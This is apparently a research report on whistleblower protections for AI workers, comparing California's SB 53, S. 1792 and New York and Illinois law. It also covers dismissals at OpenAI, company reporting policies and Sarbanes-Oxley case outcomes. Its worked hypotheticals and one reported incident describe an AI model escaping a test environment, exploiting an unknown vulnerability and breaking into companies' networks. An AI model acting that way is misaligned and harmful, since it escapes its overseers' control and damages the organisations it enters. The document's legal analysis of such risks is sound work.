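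The evaluator has the weakest legal protection, though they may be best placed to see the problem. California's SB 1047, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models*, would have barred both a developer and its contractors from retaliating. SB 53 has no such rule for contractors. Its definition of a covered employee doesn't specify whose employee the person must be, so the evaluator could argue that the developer may not use a contract to silence them. The drafting history weakens that argument, because legislators removed a clause that protected outside organisations.

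In Illinois and New York, the danger must come from an activity, policy or practice "of the employer". An evaluator employed by an outside group would probably not be protected for reporting that a developer's model is dangerous, because the model does not belong to the group. That might change if the group ran the test on its own servers, because the dangerous practice would then be partly its own. Illinois's new subsection (e) omits the words "of the employer", so an evaluator who reported that the developer had violated the state's AI act, and not merely that the model was dangerous, would have a good claim if the outside group retaliated.

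### A $400 million loss

Suppose instead that the four expect a loss of $400 million, with fewer than 50 people seriously hurt. SB 53 and section 20 of the Illinois act no longer protect a warning about the danger, because the harm falls below their shared threshold. SB 1047 probably would not have protected it either, since its threshold was $500 million, though one could argue that its clause on other grave harms "of comparable severity" applies. The results under New York's law, S. 1792 and Illinois's Whistleblower Act stay the same because none sets a minimum loss. The Illinois researcher and engineer are therefore still protected, but a researcher in California is not.

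An expected loss of $400 million could also mean a one-in-five chance of losing $2 billion. The test in SB 53 is whether there is a "foreseeable and material risk" of damage above $1 billion, so such a warning could still qualify if a court considered a one-in-five chance material. A researcher who gave the attorney general only the average would have left out the chance of a loss above $1 billion, which matters most under this test.

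LawAI argues that such calculations will discourage people from reporting, because AI risks are new and hard to quantify. It notes that SB 53's wording suggests a risk of 49 deaths is not serious enough to report. If a developer loses control of a model and one person is injured, SB 53 requires the developer to report a critical safety incident. But the danger clause does not protect a safety researcher who foresees that injury and warns the state, unless the risk is also catastrophic.

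The threshold is even harder to meet because all the harm must come from a "single incident." LawAI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels at different times. Another example, suggested by the July breach, is a model that enters ten companies' networks over several days and costs each of them $200 million. The total is $2 billion, but a developer could call that ten incidents. The researcher would answer that they all followed from one loss of control. The researcher's reading seems better, but the developer could point out that legislators deleted an earlier reference to schemes and courses of conduct.

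The older standard also has a limit. New York requires a danger to "public health or safety", which may not exist if the model would break into a games studio instead of a hospital supplier and the only harm would be financial. The state's courts do not apply the phrase to every kind of wrongdoing. In a ruling summarised by Leagle, a New York court held that an employer's alleged failure to check applicants' immigration status was not such a danger. Under SB 53, $2 billion in property damage can be a catastrophic risk, but the worker must also reasonably believe that it endangers public health or safety. SB 1047 did not add this requirement, and S. 1792 eases it by including national security.

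### A report to a journalist

If the four take the same warning to a newspaper, none of the five texts clearly protects any of them. Even Illinois's subsection (e), which does not specify who must receive a report, would not protect someone who reported only a danger.

The strongest argument for such narrow channels is that they protect trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold warn that a very broad law could let disgruntled employees take valuable technical information and hand it to competitors. A report to an attorney general carries much less of this risk than a disclosure to a newspaper, which competitors can read. Public disclosure could also weaken security. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the OpenAI model exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, and a public warning that described such a flaw before anyone had fixed it could help criminals.

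These arguments justify keeping technical details confidential, but they are less convincing against a worker who tells the public, in general terms, that a dangerous test will start tomorrow and that the attorney general has not replied. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when earlier reports have brought no adequate action within a reasonable time, when the danger is imminent and serious, or when the worker reasonably believes that using official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or a cover-up. They would exclude classified information from this protection. Their proposal does not separately protect trade secrets, so it would need a further limit to answer Bullock and Arnold's concern.

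Suppose a researcher warns California's attorney general on Monday, speaks to a reporter on Thursday and is fired on Friday. SB 53 protects the report to the attorney general, and the developer would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the researcher for the interview alone. A developer with a firm and consistently applied rule against leaks might well be able to prove that.

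### Who is "responsible" for risk

LawAI finds it unclear which employees SB 53 covers. On a broad reading, the law could cover anyone who works on information security, because critical safety incidents include some cases of unauthorised access to model weights. On a narrow reading, it could cover only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way, but expects that a court may have to decide.

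The restriction should produce better-informed reports because, as LawAI acknowledges, the people responsible for these risks are likely to understand them best. An attorney general's office with few AI specialists has good reason to want such reports. But in the breakout case, the person who knows that the test environment has a hole in it might be the engineer who maintains the network. The requirement of reasonable cause already filters out badly informed reports, based on the worker's evidence rather than their job.

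Luskin objects more broadly that SB 53 leaves out contractors, consultants, external auditors and many of the developer's own employees. The usual reply about employees is that § 1102.5 still protects any of them who report a violation. Luskin finds the clause preserving that right unclear, though its text is fairly plain. But § 1102.5 doesn't protect an engineer who reports a danger that the developer's safety framework failed to anticipate, and it doesn't protect contractors, consultants or auditors whichever of the two they report.

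Luskin also suggests that excluded workers could bring a public policy claim for wrongful discharge under California's common law. This might help the engineer, who could argue that SB 53 itself expresses a policy favouring warnings about catastrophic risk. The developer would reply that legislators chose which employees to protect and left the engineer out. The contract tester and the evaluator would have a more basic problem, because the developer never employed them and so could not discharge them.

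### An honest hunch

Suppose the researcher has only one strange log entry and a strong suspicion. The researcher can still use SB 53's anonymous internal channel, which requires only good faith, but the law's ban on retaliation might not protect them. LawAI points out that even if the researcher uses the channel as intended, the company could work out who sent the report and retaliate, and the researcher would have no claim under the new section. LawAI adds that companies can probably identify many anonymous reporters, especially if few people are allowed to use the channel, and that SB 53 does not expressly forbid them to try.

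Requiring reasonable cause leaves a fairly small gap in protection, since it excludes only people whose beliefs are honest but unreasonable. A safety specialist who can explain why a log entry looked alarming will often have reasonable cause. Still, a researcher may not know beforehand whether a court would find their belief reasonable, and an internal channel is most useful for early suspicions like these. Illinois largely avoids the problem if the researcher tells a supervisor, because its Whistleblower Act requires only good faith.

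Under SB 53, whistleblowers would have to show reasonable cause to believe that there is a foreseeable and material risk. Luskin overstates the difficulty by arguing that they would have to show the risk itself, and that this departs from standard whistleblower law. New York's law and S. 1792 also require a reasonable belief. SB 53 differs in the size and type of harm that the worker must reasonably believe in.

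### What retaliation would cost the developer

LawAI has criticized California's $10,000 penalty for retaliation. A company at SB 53's revenue threshold takes in that much in about ten and a half minutes.

Private lawsuits are a better deterrent. Using self-reported data, Gitau and colleagues put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. For an engineer on that pay who spent a year out of work, double back pay under S. 1792 would come to about $1.1 million if a court counted the equity and about $480,000 to $620,000 if it did not. They cite *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, in which a court held that stock options were not wages, to show that the question is unsettled, and they want Congress to state that back pay includes equity.

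Even $1.1 million is small relative to a frontier developer's finances. Gitau and colleagues therefore propose a federal penalty of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue ($50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion) and criminal penalties for individuals who knowingly retaliate. A developer may also worry that a lawsuit could force it to hand over internal messages and test results, and that the publicity could make it harder to recruit safety researchers.

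It is unclear whether the researcher could recover damages in California, since neither SB 53 nor § 1102.5 clearly provides them to someone who reported only a danger. Luskin rightly criticises SB 53's silence on this. But the common-law claim that Luskin recommends for excluded workers would probably be stronger for the researcher than for them, because firing a covered employee for a protected report plainly violates a policy written into statute.

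### "Failure to appropriately respond"

Suppose the researcher tells a manager about the weak test environment, and the developer adds one more firewall and goes ahead. The researcher thinks the firewall is useless and warns a federal agency. Gitau and colleagues argue that S. 1792 would let the developer defend itself by saying that it did respond. They say that no other federal whistleblower law has the bill's wording about an appropriate response, that courts would need years to work out what it means, and that the whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response.

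The burden is a little lighter than that, because the researcher would need only a reasonable belief that the firewall was useless. But the researcher would still have to defend two beliefs instead of one, and a developer usually knows more than any single employee about what it has done in response. One could defend the phrase as a way to encourage companies to fix problems before the government hears of them, but New York's duty to notify a supervisor does this more clearly and has exceptions for emergencies. Deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues recommend, would make S. 1792 easier to use while keeping the requirement of a substantial and specific danger.

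### Evaluators, visa holders and spouses

S. 1792 does not clearly protect outside evaluators from a developer that cuts off their access to a model, as Gitau and colleagues point out. They note that evaluators often work under partnerships in which the developer pays nothing, and may see the developer report results selectively or design a test to understate what a model can do.

One proposal is to protect anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and to extend the ban on retaliation to any organisation that can influence that person's work. Its proponents cite *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of a public company's contractors. Developers might respond to such a law by giving fewer outsiders access. This objection is serious where outside testing is voluntary, but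 weaker in Illinois, where large developers will have to admit auditors from 2028.

For a researcher on an H-1B or similar visa, losing the job can mean losing the right to stay in the country. S. 1792 bans discrimination "in any other manner", which could well include withdrawing a visa petition, but a worker may have to leave long before the case is over. Gitau and colleagues would let whistleblowers in this position stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while a complaint is pending, and would let courts intervene early. The aviation procedures that S. 1792 borrows already provide for temporary reinstatement if the Labor Department initially finds for the worker, but reinstatement does not by itself restore a visa. New York treats a threat to report a worker to the immigration authorities as retaliation, but that is a different abuse.

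LawAI observes that SB 53 does not protect family members, although many couples in the San Francisco Bay Area both work in AI. Section 1102.5 does protect them, but only if their relative's report concerned a violation of law. If the researcher warned of a danger without reporting a violation, a developer that punished the researcher's spouse for it might violate neither provision.

### What the state could repair by interpretation

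Ganz and Koch accept that SB 53 puts too much responsibility on individual employees, but argue that good implementation could shift some of it back to developers. They say the Office of Emergency Services can specify the details of required risk assessments. If it demanded detailed reports, developers would have to disclose many of the dangers that employees must now reveal at their own risk.

The statute gives the office limited power. It must set up systems for receiving incident reports and confidential summaries of risk assessments, and it may recognise equivalent federal reporting rules. But developers write their own frameworks, and large developers may propose their own reasonable schedule for sending summaries. The office could use a form to request more detail, but a developer that left part of it blank might argue that the law requires only a summary.

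The question of who is covered is more open to interpretation. The California Legislature directed that SB 53 "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which supports a broad reading of "responsible". The attorney general could publish guidance that network engineers and security staff qualify. Courts would not have to follow it, but it would reassure employees and make developers more cautious. Developers will also show whom they consider covered when they choose which employees receive the required notice of whistleblower rights. An engineer who had received a notice would be in a good position to claim protection. Official guidance could not lower the $1 billion threshold or add journalists to the list of recipients for protected disclosures.

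Ganz and Koch also stress the need for expertise in government. In a survey by AIWI, every respondent from a frontier lab had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. Ganz and Koch report that the attorney general's office had announced plans to hire an AI expert. Expertise would help officials assess the researcher's warning, but LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. If courts accept California's nuisance claim against OpenAI, the attorney general might be able to use the same theory to stop a dangerous test before a model escapes.

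### What courts have yet to decide

Every "probably" in the table is a prediction about how judges would read the wording, and a single ruling could change several of them. A court that read "responsible" broadly would protect many engineers in California, and Illinois courts might follow because their statute uses almost the same definition. A narrow reading could leave those engineers unprotected in both states. Lawyers have more precedents for the older phrases, but those precedents concern employers very different from AI developers.

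Court rulings may also be slow because developers and employees can settle. Luskin notes that SB 53, unlike S. 1792, permits agreements that send disputes to private arbitration. An arbitrator's decision does not bind later courts, and the public may never see it.

The worked example also takes as given why each person lost their work, which is the hardest question of fact. A real developer would probably cite poor performance, a reorganisation or a breach of confidentiality. We also cannot tell from the statutes how many people would stay silent because they were unsure whether they qualified for protection. The attorney general's annual reports, due from 2027, will give some information about the warnings that covered employees send, but none about those they decide not to send.

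## Recorded cases, company policies and the first year of SB 53

Few AI workers are publicly known to have lost their jobs after raising a concern. The two best-known cases are both from OpenAI, which said both times that it dismissed the worker for another reason.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or important algorithms. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had shared the memo with colleagues and some managers, and later with members of the board after a serious security incident. By his account, he received a formal warning for going to the board.

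OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, accusing him of leaking. He told Patel that the leak was a planning document about future safety measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. He also said the company had told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo. OpenAI told The New York Times that his concerns had not led to his departure.

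Both explanations could be partly true. Under the test in *Lawson*, Aschenbrenner would only have had to show that the memo contributed to the decision, and a manager's remark to that effect would be strong evidence if he could prove it was made. OpenAI would then have had to prove that it would have fired him for the leak alone.

But that test applies only if the report was protected. California's § 1102.5 would have covered the memo only if Aschenbrenner had reasonable cause to believe that the weak security broke a law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act fits his case much better because it covers security lapses as well as lawbreaking, but it would probably not have protected him for sending a document to three outsiders.

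### Ryan Beiermeister

Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed the "adult mode" that Sam Altman announced in October 2025, which would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI fired her in January 2026 after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination, according to TechSpot's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* reported that Beiermeister denied discriminating against anyone and that the dismissal followed a leave of absence.

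The order of events is consistent with retaliation, but also with an unrelated complaint against a senior employee who had disagreed with a product decision. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need to know when the colleague complained, who decided to dismiss Beiermeister, whether they knew of her objections, and how OpenAI had treated other people accused of the same thing. Companies seldom release such records, partly to protect the person who complained, but a worker who sues can force them to hand over the evidence.

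SB 53 had been in force for only days or weeks when OpenAI dismissed her. Its danger clause probably would not have protected her, because sexual content in a chatbot is not among the causes of catastrophic risk the law lists. Section 1102.5 would have applied if she had reasonably believed the feature would break a law, such as one protecting children, and had told a manager so.

### A settlement, and people who spoke out and kept working

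Someone brought a wrongful termination claim against Google, saying the company had fired them for speaking up about research misconduct. Google tried to have the claim dismissed and then settled, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*, a page calling on developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. Employers settle weak claims as well as strong ones, so the settlement is little evidence of whether the claim had merit.

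Publicly criticizing one developer doesn't necessarily end a career in the industry. Neel Nanda, the only person to sign the "Right to Warn" letter by name while working at one of the companies concerned, still works at Google DeepMind, where he leads a research team, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who had left OpenAI before they signed, now work at Anthropic. But these three are prominent researchers whose skills are in great demand, and the four OpenAI employees who signed while still there did so anonymously.

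### What staff know and trust

Evidence about less prominent employees comes mostly from AIWI, which interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier companies. It reports that a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal whistleblowing system. One former insider said that managers automatically found out when someone took training on whistleblowing. In a separate anonymous survey, one respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected that using them would lead to subtle consequences rather than dismissal, and subtle retaliation is the hardest kind to prove.

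In preliminary results from the same research, "extremely low percentages" of insiders trusted the government to act quickly and knowledgeably on reports, according to AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*, written before SB 53 became law. The paper does not give the percentages or the number of respondents, so the finding could rest on only a few people. AIWI recruited partly by asking readers to take the survey and pass it on to colleagues, and people who follow a whistleblower organisation may well be more worried or disillusioned than other insiders.

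AIWI has since developed a more careful survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The survey is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. To keep out impostors, AIWI recruits through channels that give a first indication of who is responding, asks trivial questions that only insiders could answer, and removes responses that contradict themselves. Respondents need not name their employer, which protects them but will limit comparisons between companies. AIWI promises to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. There may be an innocent explanation, but the apparent contradiction could deter the most cautious employees. In June 2026 AIWI was still inviting responses and had not published results.

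For now, the interviews and surveys show that ignorance and distrust exist at frontier companies, but not how common they are.

### What the five companies have published

Of the five leading American developers, only OpenAI has published its full whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Anthropic has published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's plan for managing dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by late January 2026. Google DeepMind described its policy as public in a 2025 survey, but it was referring to Google's general code of conduct and said that several internal policies also covered whistleblowing.

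That survey came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies the institute graded in late 2025 responded and that Meta did not. The table combines the answers in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) with the governance grades in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Three of the four indicators behind the governance grade concern whistleblowing.

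| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy published by January 2026 | Full policy | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | General code of conduct | None | None |
| What staff can report | Lawbreaking; breaches of the safety framework; other credible safety concerns; pressure to compromise safety | The same, plus misleading statements about AI capabilities | The same as Anthropic | No answer | Lawbreaking |
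| Anonymous reporting | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, with technical safeguards | No answer | Yes, with no safeguards specified |
| Agreements that could deter safety disclosures | Limit public disclosure only | None | Limit public disclosure only | No answer | No answer |
| Governance grade, July 2026 | C | B | C- | D+ | F |

The companies described their own policies, and outsiders can check only what is public. The institute asked whether company policy protected disclosures to outside parties such as regulators, journalists and civil society groups when internal channels failed. OpenAI chose the broadest answer, "Full", but added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also chose "Full". If their policies do protect workers who go to journalists, they go further than SB 53,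 but neither has published a text that an employee could hold it to.

xAI's answers were the weakest. Its policy covered only violations of law, protected outside reports only to regulators, set no deadlines and named no forms of retaliation. A safety researcher at xAI who was worried about a lawful but dangerous model would have found nothing in it to rely on. xAI did not answer the institute's survey for the 2026 index, while Meta did.

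The Future of Life Institute found the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but judged that the company undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. By contrast, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements since June and would not enforce existing ones, according to AIWI.

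Two of the seven experts who set the institute's grades have taken sides on this subject. Sneha Revanur is president of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, and Stuart Russell endorsed the "Right to Warn" letter. Even a less critical source would struggle to defend some of these policies. AIWI cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three.

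The Information reported that an unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI began campaigning for companies to publish their policies.

### OpenAI's new policy

OpenAI first published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024, five months after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy was three pages long and mostly about misconduct. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised it for being too general and for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

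OpenAI replaced its earlier policy on 12 January 2026, less than two weeks after SB 53 took effect. The new 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers contractors and interns as well as employees. It adds a separate category of "AI Safety Concerns", which includes any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The category has no minimum threshold of 50 people harmed or $1 billion in damage. Its examples range from a model that produces biased outputs to a failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published safety plan.

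The policy also states that staff may go to an outside authority, including Congress, without notifying OpenAI first. It links to the California attorney general's hotline and mentions using it to report OpenAI's failure to comply with SB 53 or "potentially catastrophic safety issues".

SB 53 clearly influenced the text of OpenAI's new policy, but it may not have prompted the revision. AIWI had sent OpenAI a critique of the 2024 policy, and OpenAI replied that a revision was already under way. OpenAI also had to comply with European whistleblower law. AIWI counts eight of its 13 recommendations as wholly or partly addressed by the new policy.

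AIWI also praised the new deadlines, under which OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. However, these deadlines are in the policy's section on misconduct. In the section on AI safety concerns, OpenAI promises only that its compliance team will follow up and tell an anonymous reporter when its review has finished. OpenAI says this review checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and is not a formal investigation. A researcher who thinks those people are well informed but making a terrible decision may get little from the process.

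AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy does not promise the monthly updates, the quarterly reports to officers and directors or the notice of rights that SB 53 requires. The law does not require the policy to mention them, and OpenAI may do all three anyway. But an employee who reads only the policy will not learn what the law entitles them to.

The policy's definition of good faith also differs from the usual one. OpenAI defines it as a "reasonable belief" that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention, which is close to the stricter standard of reasonable cause. The policy's example of bad faith is a knowingly false report, so an honest employee with only a weak hunch fits neither the definition nor the example.

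OpenAI lets employees in any job use the anonymous channel. AIWI takes this as a sign that the company considers all its employees covered by SB 53. That interpretation would help network engineers, but opening the channel to everyone does not commit OpenAI to it in court.

The policy lists media leaks as an example of misconduct, but its appendix for the European Union says the law there may protect public disclosure, for example when an authority has failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. An OpenAI researcher in an EU country might therefore be able to warn the public lawfully about a danger that a colleague in San Francisco could report only to officials or managers.

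These promises may not be enforceable. AIWI points out that an internal policy creates legal rights only if it does so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them, and that American technology companies usually keep the right to dismiss staff at will. It advises insiders, even those at OpenAI, to consult a lawyer before raising a serious concern.

### Which developers the law reaches

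A company's obligations under SB 53 depend on whether it counts as a frontier developer. LawAI wrote that, as of 26 January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to qualify, and only OpenAI was known to be a large frontier developer. If that was right, only OpenAI definitely had to provide an anonymous internal channel. LawAI's classification of xAI is questionable, because SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue and xAI had merged with the social network X in 2025.

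The list is probably longer now, since developers have trained newer models. It also left out any company that had crossed the computing threshold without saying so. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. This suggests they expect some frontier law to apply to them, although many had already published frameworks voluntarily.

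The content of those frameworks matters because the law protects staff who report a large developer for breaking its own framework. The institute found that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear rules about who decides. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if they approached certain danger levels; employees cannot report a breach of a pledge that their company has dropped.

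### What California has set up

California has two reporting channels. Employees can use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, which existed before SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services also runs an online portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

An employee could presumably use the portal as a member of the public, but the office is not one of SB 53's listed recipients. As LawAI notes, the office is still a government agency, so § 1102.5 protects an employee who tells it about a violation of law. An engineer who reports that the company concealed an incident is therefore protected, but one who uses the portal to warn that an incident is likely may not be, and would do better to use the hotline.

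The first official figures will come from the attorney general's annual reports on employees' disclosures, which start from 1 January 2027, according to the statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack. Each report goes to the legislature and the governor. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or an employee's confidentiality, as Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* sets out.

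Until then there is no official count, and journalists cannot obtain the reports because SB 53 exempts them from public records requests, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. The official count will be partial because it will cover only reports from covered employees that the attorney general has reviewed, leaving out warnings that went only to a manager or a federal agency. It need not include a violation that an engineer outside the safety team reported under § 1102.5. If only a few people report, the attorney general may have to withhold most of the detail, since the subject of a report could reveal who sent it.

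Lawsuits under § 1107.1, SB 53's ban on retaliation, would give the public a different source of information, though private settlements and arbitration can keep disputes hidden.

### Carnegie's study of implementation

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a long study of the law on 10 November 2026. Scott Singer was the lead writer of *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and 12 colleagues. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the results, while government bodies check their claims. It predicts that California's early choices will shape the system for years, especially those about which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials sort through incident reports.

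They conclude that the law is a critical first step, but that California still needs to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Employees could help with both by telling officials when a company's account is incomplete, which is hard to notice from the company's disclosures alone.

Several contributors to the study have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

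### How to read a low number

A low number of disclosures in the attorney general's first report, such as three, would be ambiguous. It might mean that SB 53 is working well: developers know that employees can go to the state, so they deal with concerns early and few employees need to report. It might also mean that very few dangers meet the law's high threshold, or that employees stayed silent because they feared retaliation, did not know their rights, doubted that they were "responsible" for risk, or thought that officials would not understand them. A high number would be ambiguous too, since people report more when they trust the system.

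OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 offers a partial check, because something serious did happen. If the attorney general's report is detailed enough to show that no covered employees warned the state beforehand, either none of them foresaw the breach, or those who did told only the company, told another authority, or told no one. Investigators could ask the people involved which it was.

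AIWI wants AI companies to publish how many internal reports they receive, how many are anonymous, how many whistleblowers complain of retaliation and how many later leave. It found that no major AI company publishes such figures, whereas a 2024 study of 70 Dutch firms found that 54 per cent published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Large developers in California should already have some of these numbers from their quarterly reports to officers and directors.

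## Studies of whistleblower laws in other industries

It will take years of disputes to show how courts apply SB 53 and the laws modelled on it. Researchers have already counted the outcomes of years of disputes under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

Congress wrote the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower clause after the energy company Enron collapsed. Sherron Watkins, an accountant there, had warned the chief executive about improper accounting. Her supervisor then tried to fire her, and Enron asked its outside lawyers whether it could. Moberly (2012), in *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions*, recounts that the lawyers found nothing in Texas or federal law to protect her.

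The new clause let employees of publicly traded companies bring a claim if their employer punished them for reporting fraud. It used the same two-step burden of proof as California and S. 1792. One legal scholar called the clause the "gold standard" of whistleblower protection, but few workers who relied on it won.

### The first three years of cases

Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* analysed more than 700 decisions. They include every OSHA decision on complaints filed between August 2002 and July 2005, and every decision up to June 2006 by the Labor Department's administrative law judges, who hear appeals from OSHA. Earlier studies of employment law had mostly relied on published court opinions, which cover a small and unrepresentative share of disputes.

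OSHA ruled on 361 complaints and found for the worker in 13, or 3.6 per cent. The judges ruled on 93 and found for the worker in six, or 6.5 per cent. In fiscal 2006, after the OSHA part of the study ended, OSHA resolved another 159 cases, and no worker won. By June 2010 the Labor Department had upheld 25 claims and dismissed 1,066, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2010).

Some workers did better than these figures suggest because they settled. If settlements count as successes, about 14 per cent of the workers who complained to OSHA got something. Moberly could not find out how much the settlements were worth because the Labor Department would not release the amounts.

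Corporate defence lawyers argued that workers lost because their complaints were weak. Moberly accepts that the data cannot show how many complaints deserved to win. But the written decisions give the reasons workers lost, and workers often lost before anyone had considered whether the employer had retaliated.

| Why the worker lost | OSHA | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the 90-day deadline | 18.8% | 33.8% |
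| The act did not cover the employer | 15.4% | 28.9% |
| The act did not protect that kind of report | 18.2% | 24.1% |
| No reasonable belief | 5.6% | 14.5% |
| The report did not contribute to the punishment | 35.5% | 21.7% |
| The employer proved it would have done the same anyway | 11.7% | 14.5% |

Many decisions gave more than one reason, and the table omits some of the reasons. Together, the various limits on coverage contributed to half of employees' defeats at OSHA and two-thirds of those before judges. Procedural failures contributed to 21 per cent of defeats at OSHA and 40 per cent before judges. Judges based only four of 83 defeats solely on why the employer had acted.

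SB 53's burden of proof is generous to workers, but a worker benefits from it only after meeting the law's requirements about the worker's job, the danger reported, the worker's belief about that danger, and who received the report. A developer can defeat a claim on any of these points without explaining why it dismissed the worker. New York's section 740 gives employers fewer such ways to defeat a claim.

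Filing deadlines hurt workers' claims nearly as much as limits on coverage did. In one case, a worker agreed to delay filing while the two sides explored a settlement, and the employer agreed not to object that the claim was late. The worker filed after the deadline, and the judge dismissed the claim despite the agreement. Moberly recommended allowing at least 180 days, and in 2010 Congress extended the Sarbanes-Oxley deadline for corporate fraud whistleblowers from 90 days to 180. S. 1792 would give AI workers 90 days, a limit it borrows from aviation law.

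Outcomes also depended on which agency decided the case. When OSHA considered why the employer had acted, it found for the worker 10.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.6 per cent for the judges. The judges' figure comes from only a handful of cases, but Moberly concludes that OSHA was misapplying the burden of proof, partly because its budget was too small for proper investigations. Aviation workers, whose procedures S. 1792 would copy, won 9.8 per cent of OSHA's decisions in fiscal 2003 to 2005.

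Moberly suggested letting workers go directly to federal court instead. California, New York and Illinois already let whistleblowers sue without going through a labour agency first. This is probably a limited advantage, since employees won only 13 per cent of the employment cases federal courts decided between 1979 and 2000.

### Subsidiaries, contractors and Lawson v. FMR

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned retaliation by a public company and by any "officer, employee, contractor, subcontractor, or agent" of that company. It left unclear whether employees of a public company's privately held subsidiary could bring a claim. An early ruling gave such workers broad protection, but later judges usually rejected their claims. This question accounted for about 42 per cent of the cases in which judges found that the act did not cover the employer.

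Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who wrote the clause, protested that the Labor Department was reading it too narrowly. In 2010, Congress amended the act to cover subsidiaries and affiliates expressly, as Gitau and colleagues recount. Grassley is also the lead sponsor of S. 1792, which may explain why that bill defines "employer" so broadly.

The amendment did not settle whether the act protected contractors' employees. *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (unrelated to the California paint case) concerned two former employees of private companies that managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds were public companies but had no employees, so if the act protected only a public company's direct employees, nobody who worked on the funds could have used it.

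In March 2014, almost twelve years after the act passed, the Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that it protects employees of a public company's private contractors and subcontractors. According to SCOTUSblog's *Lawson v. FMR LLC*, Justice Ginsburg wrote the main opinion and Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Kennedy and Alito.

The Court responded to worries about the ruling's reach by pointing to possible limits. According to Morgan Lewis' *SOX Protections for Employees of Public Companies’ Contractors and Subcontractors* (2014), it suggested that a firm might count as a contractor only if its work lasted for a significant period, and that the whistleblowing might have to concern the contractor's work for the public company.

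An AI law with similar limits could protect an evaluator who spends a year testing a developer's models but not a red-teamer hired for a weekend. The ruling would help evaluators left out of current AI bills if their own employers punished them for reporting a developer, but it doesn't address developers that cut off an evaluator's access to a model.

California courts would find it hard to follow the Supreme Court's example, because the justices were interpreting the word "contractor" in the statute's text, and SB 53's whistleblower section no longer covers contractors.

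### Who brings fraud to light

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) examined who first revealed known frauds at American companies. Employees revealed 19 per cent, ahead of industry regulators (16 per cent), the media and auditors (14 per cent each) and the SEC (6 per cent). The 2009 version describes the sample as all reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004, and attributes the pattern partly to differences in access to information.

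That reason applies at least as strongly to AI workers. But employees were the source in only 19 per cent of cases. The sample cannot include undiscovered frauds, so it may overstate or understate how much employees notice.

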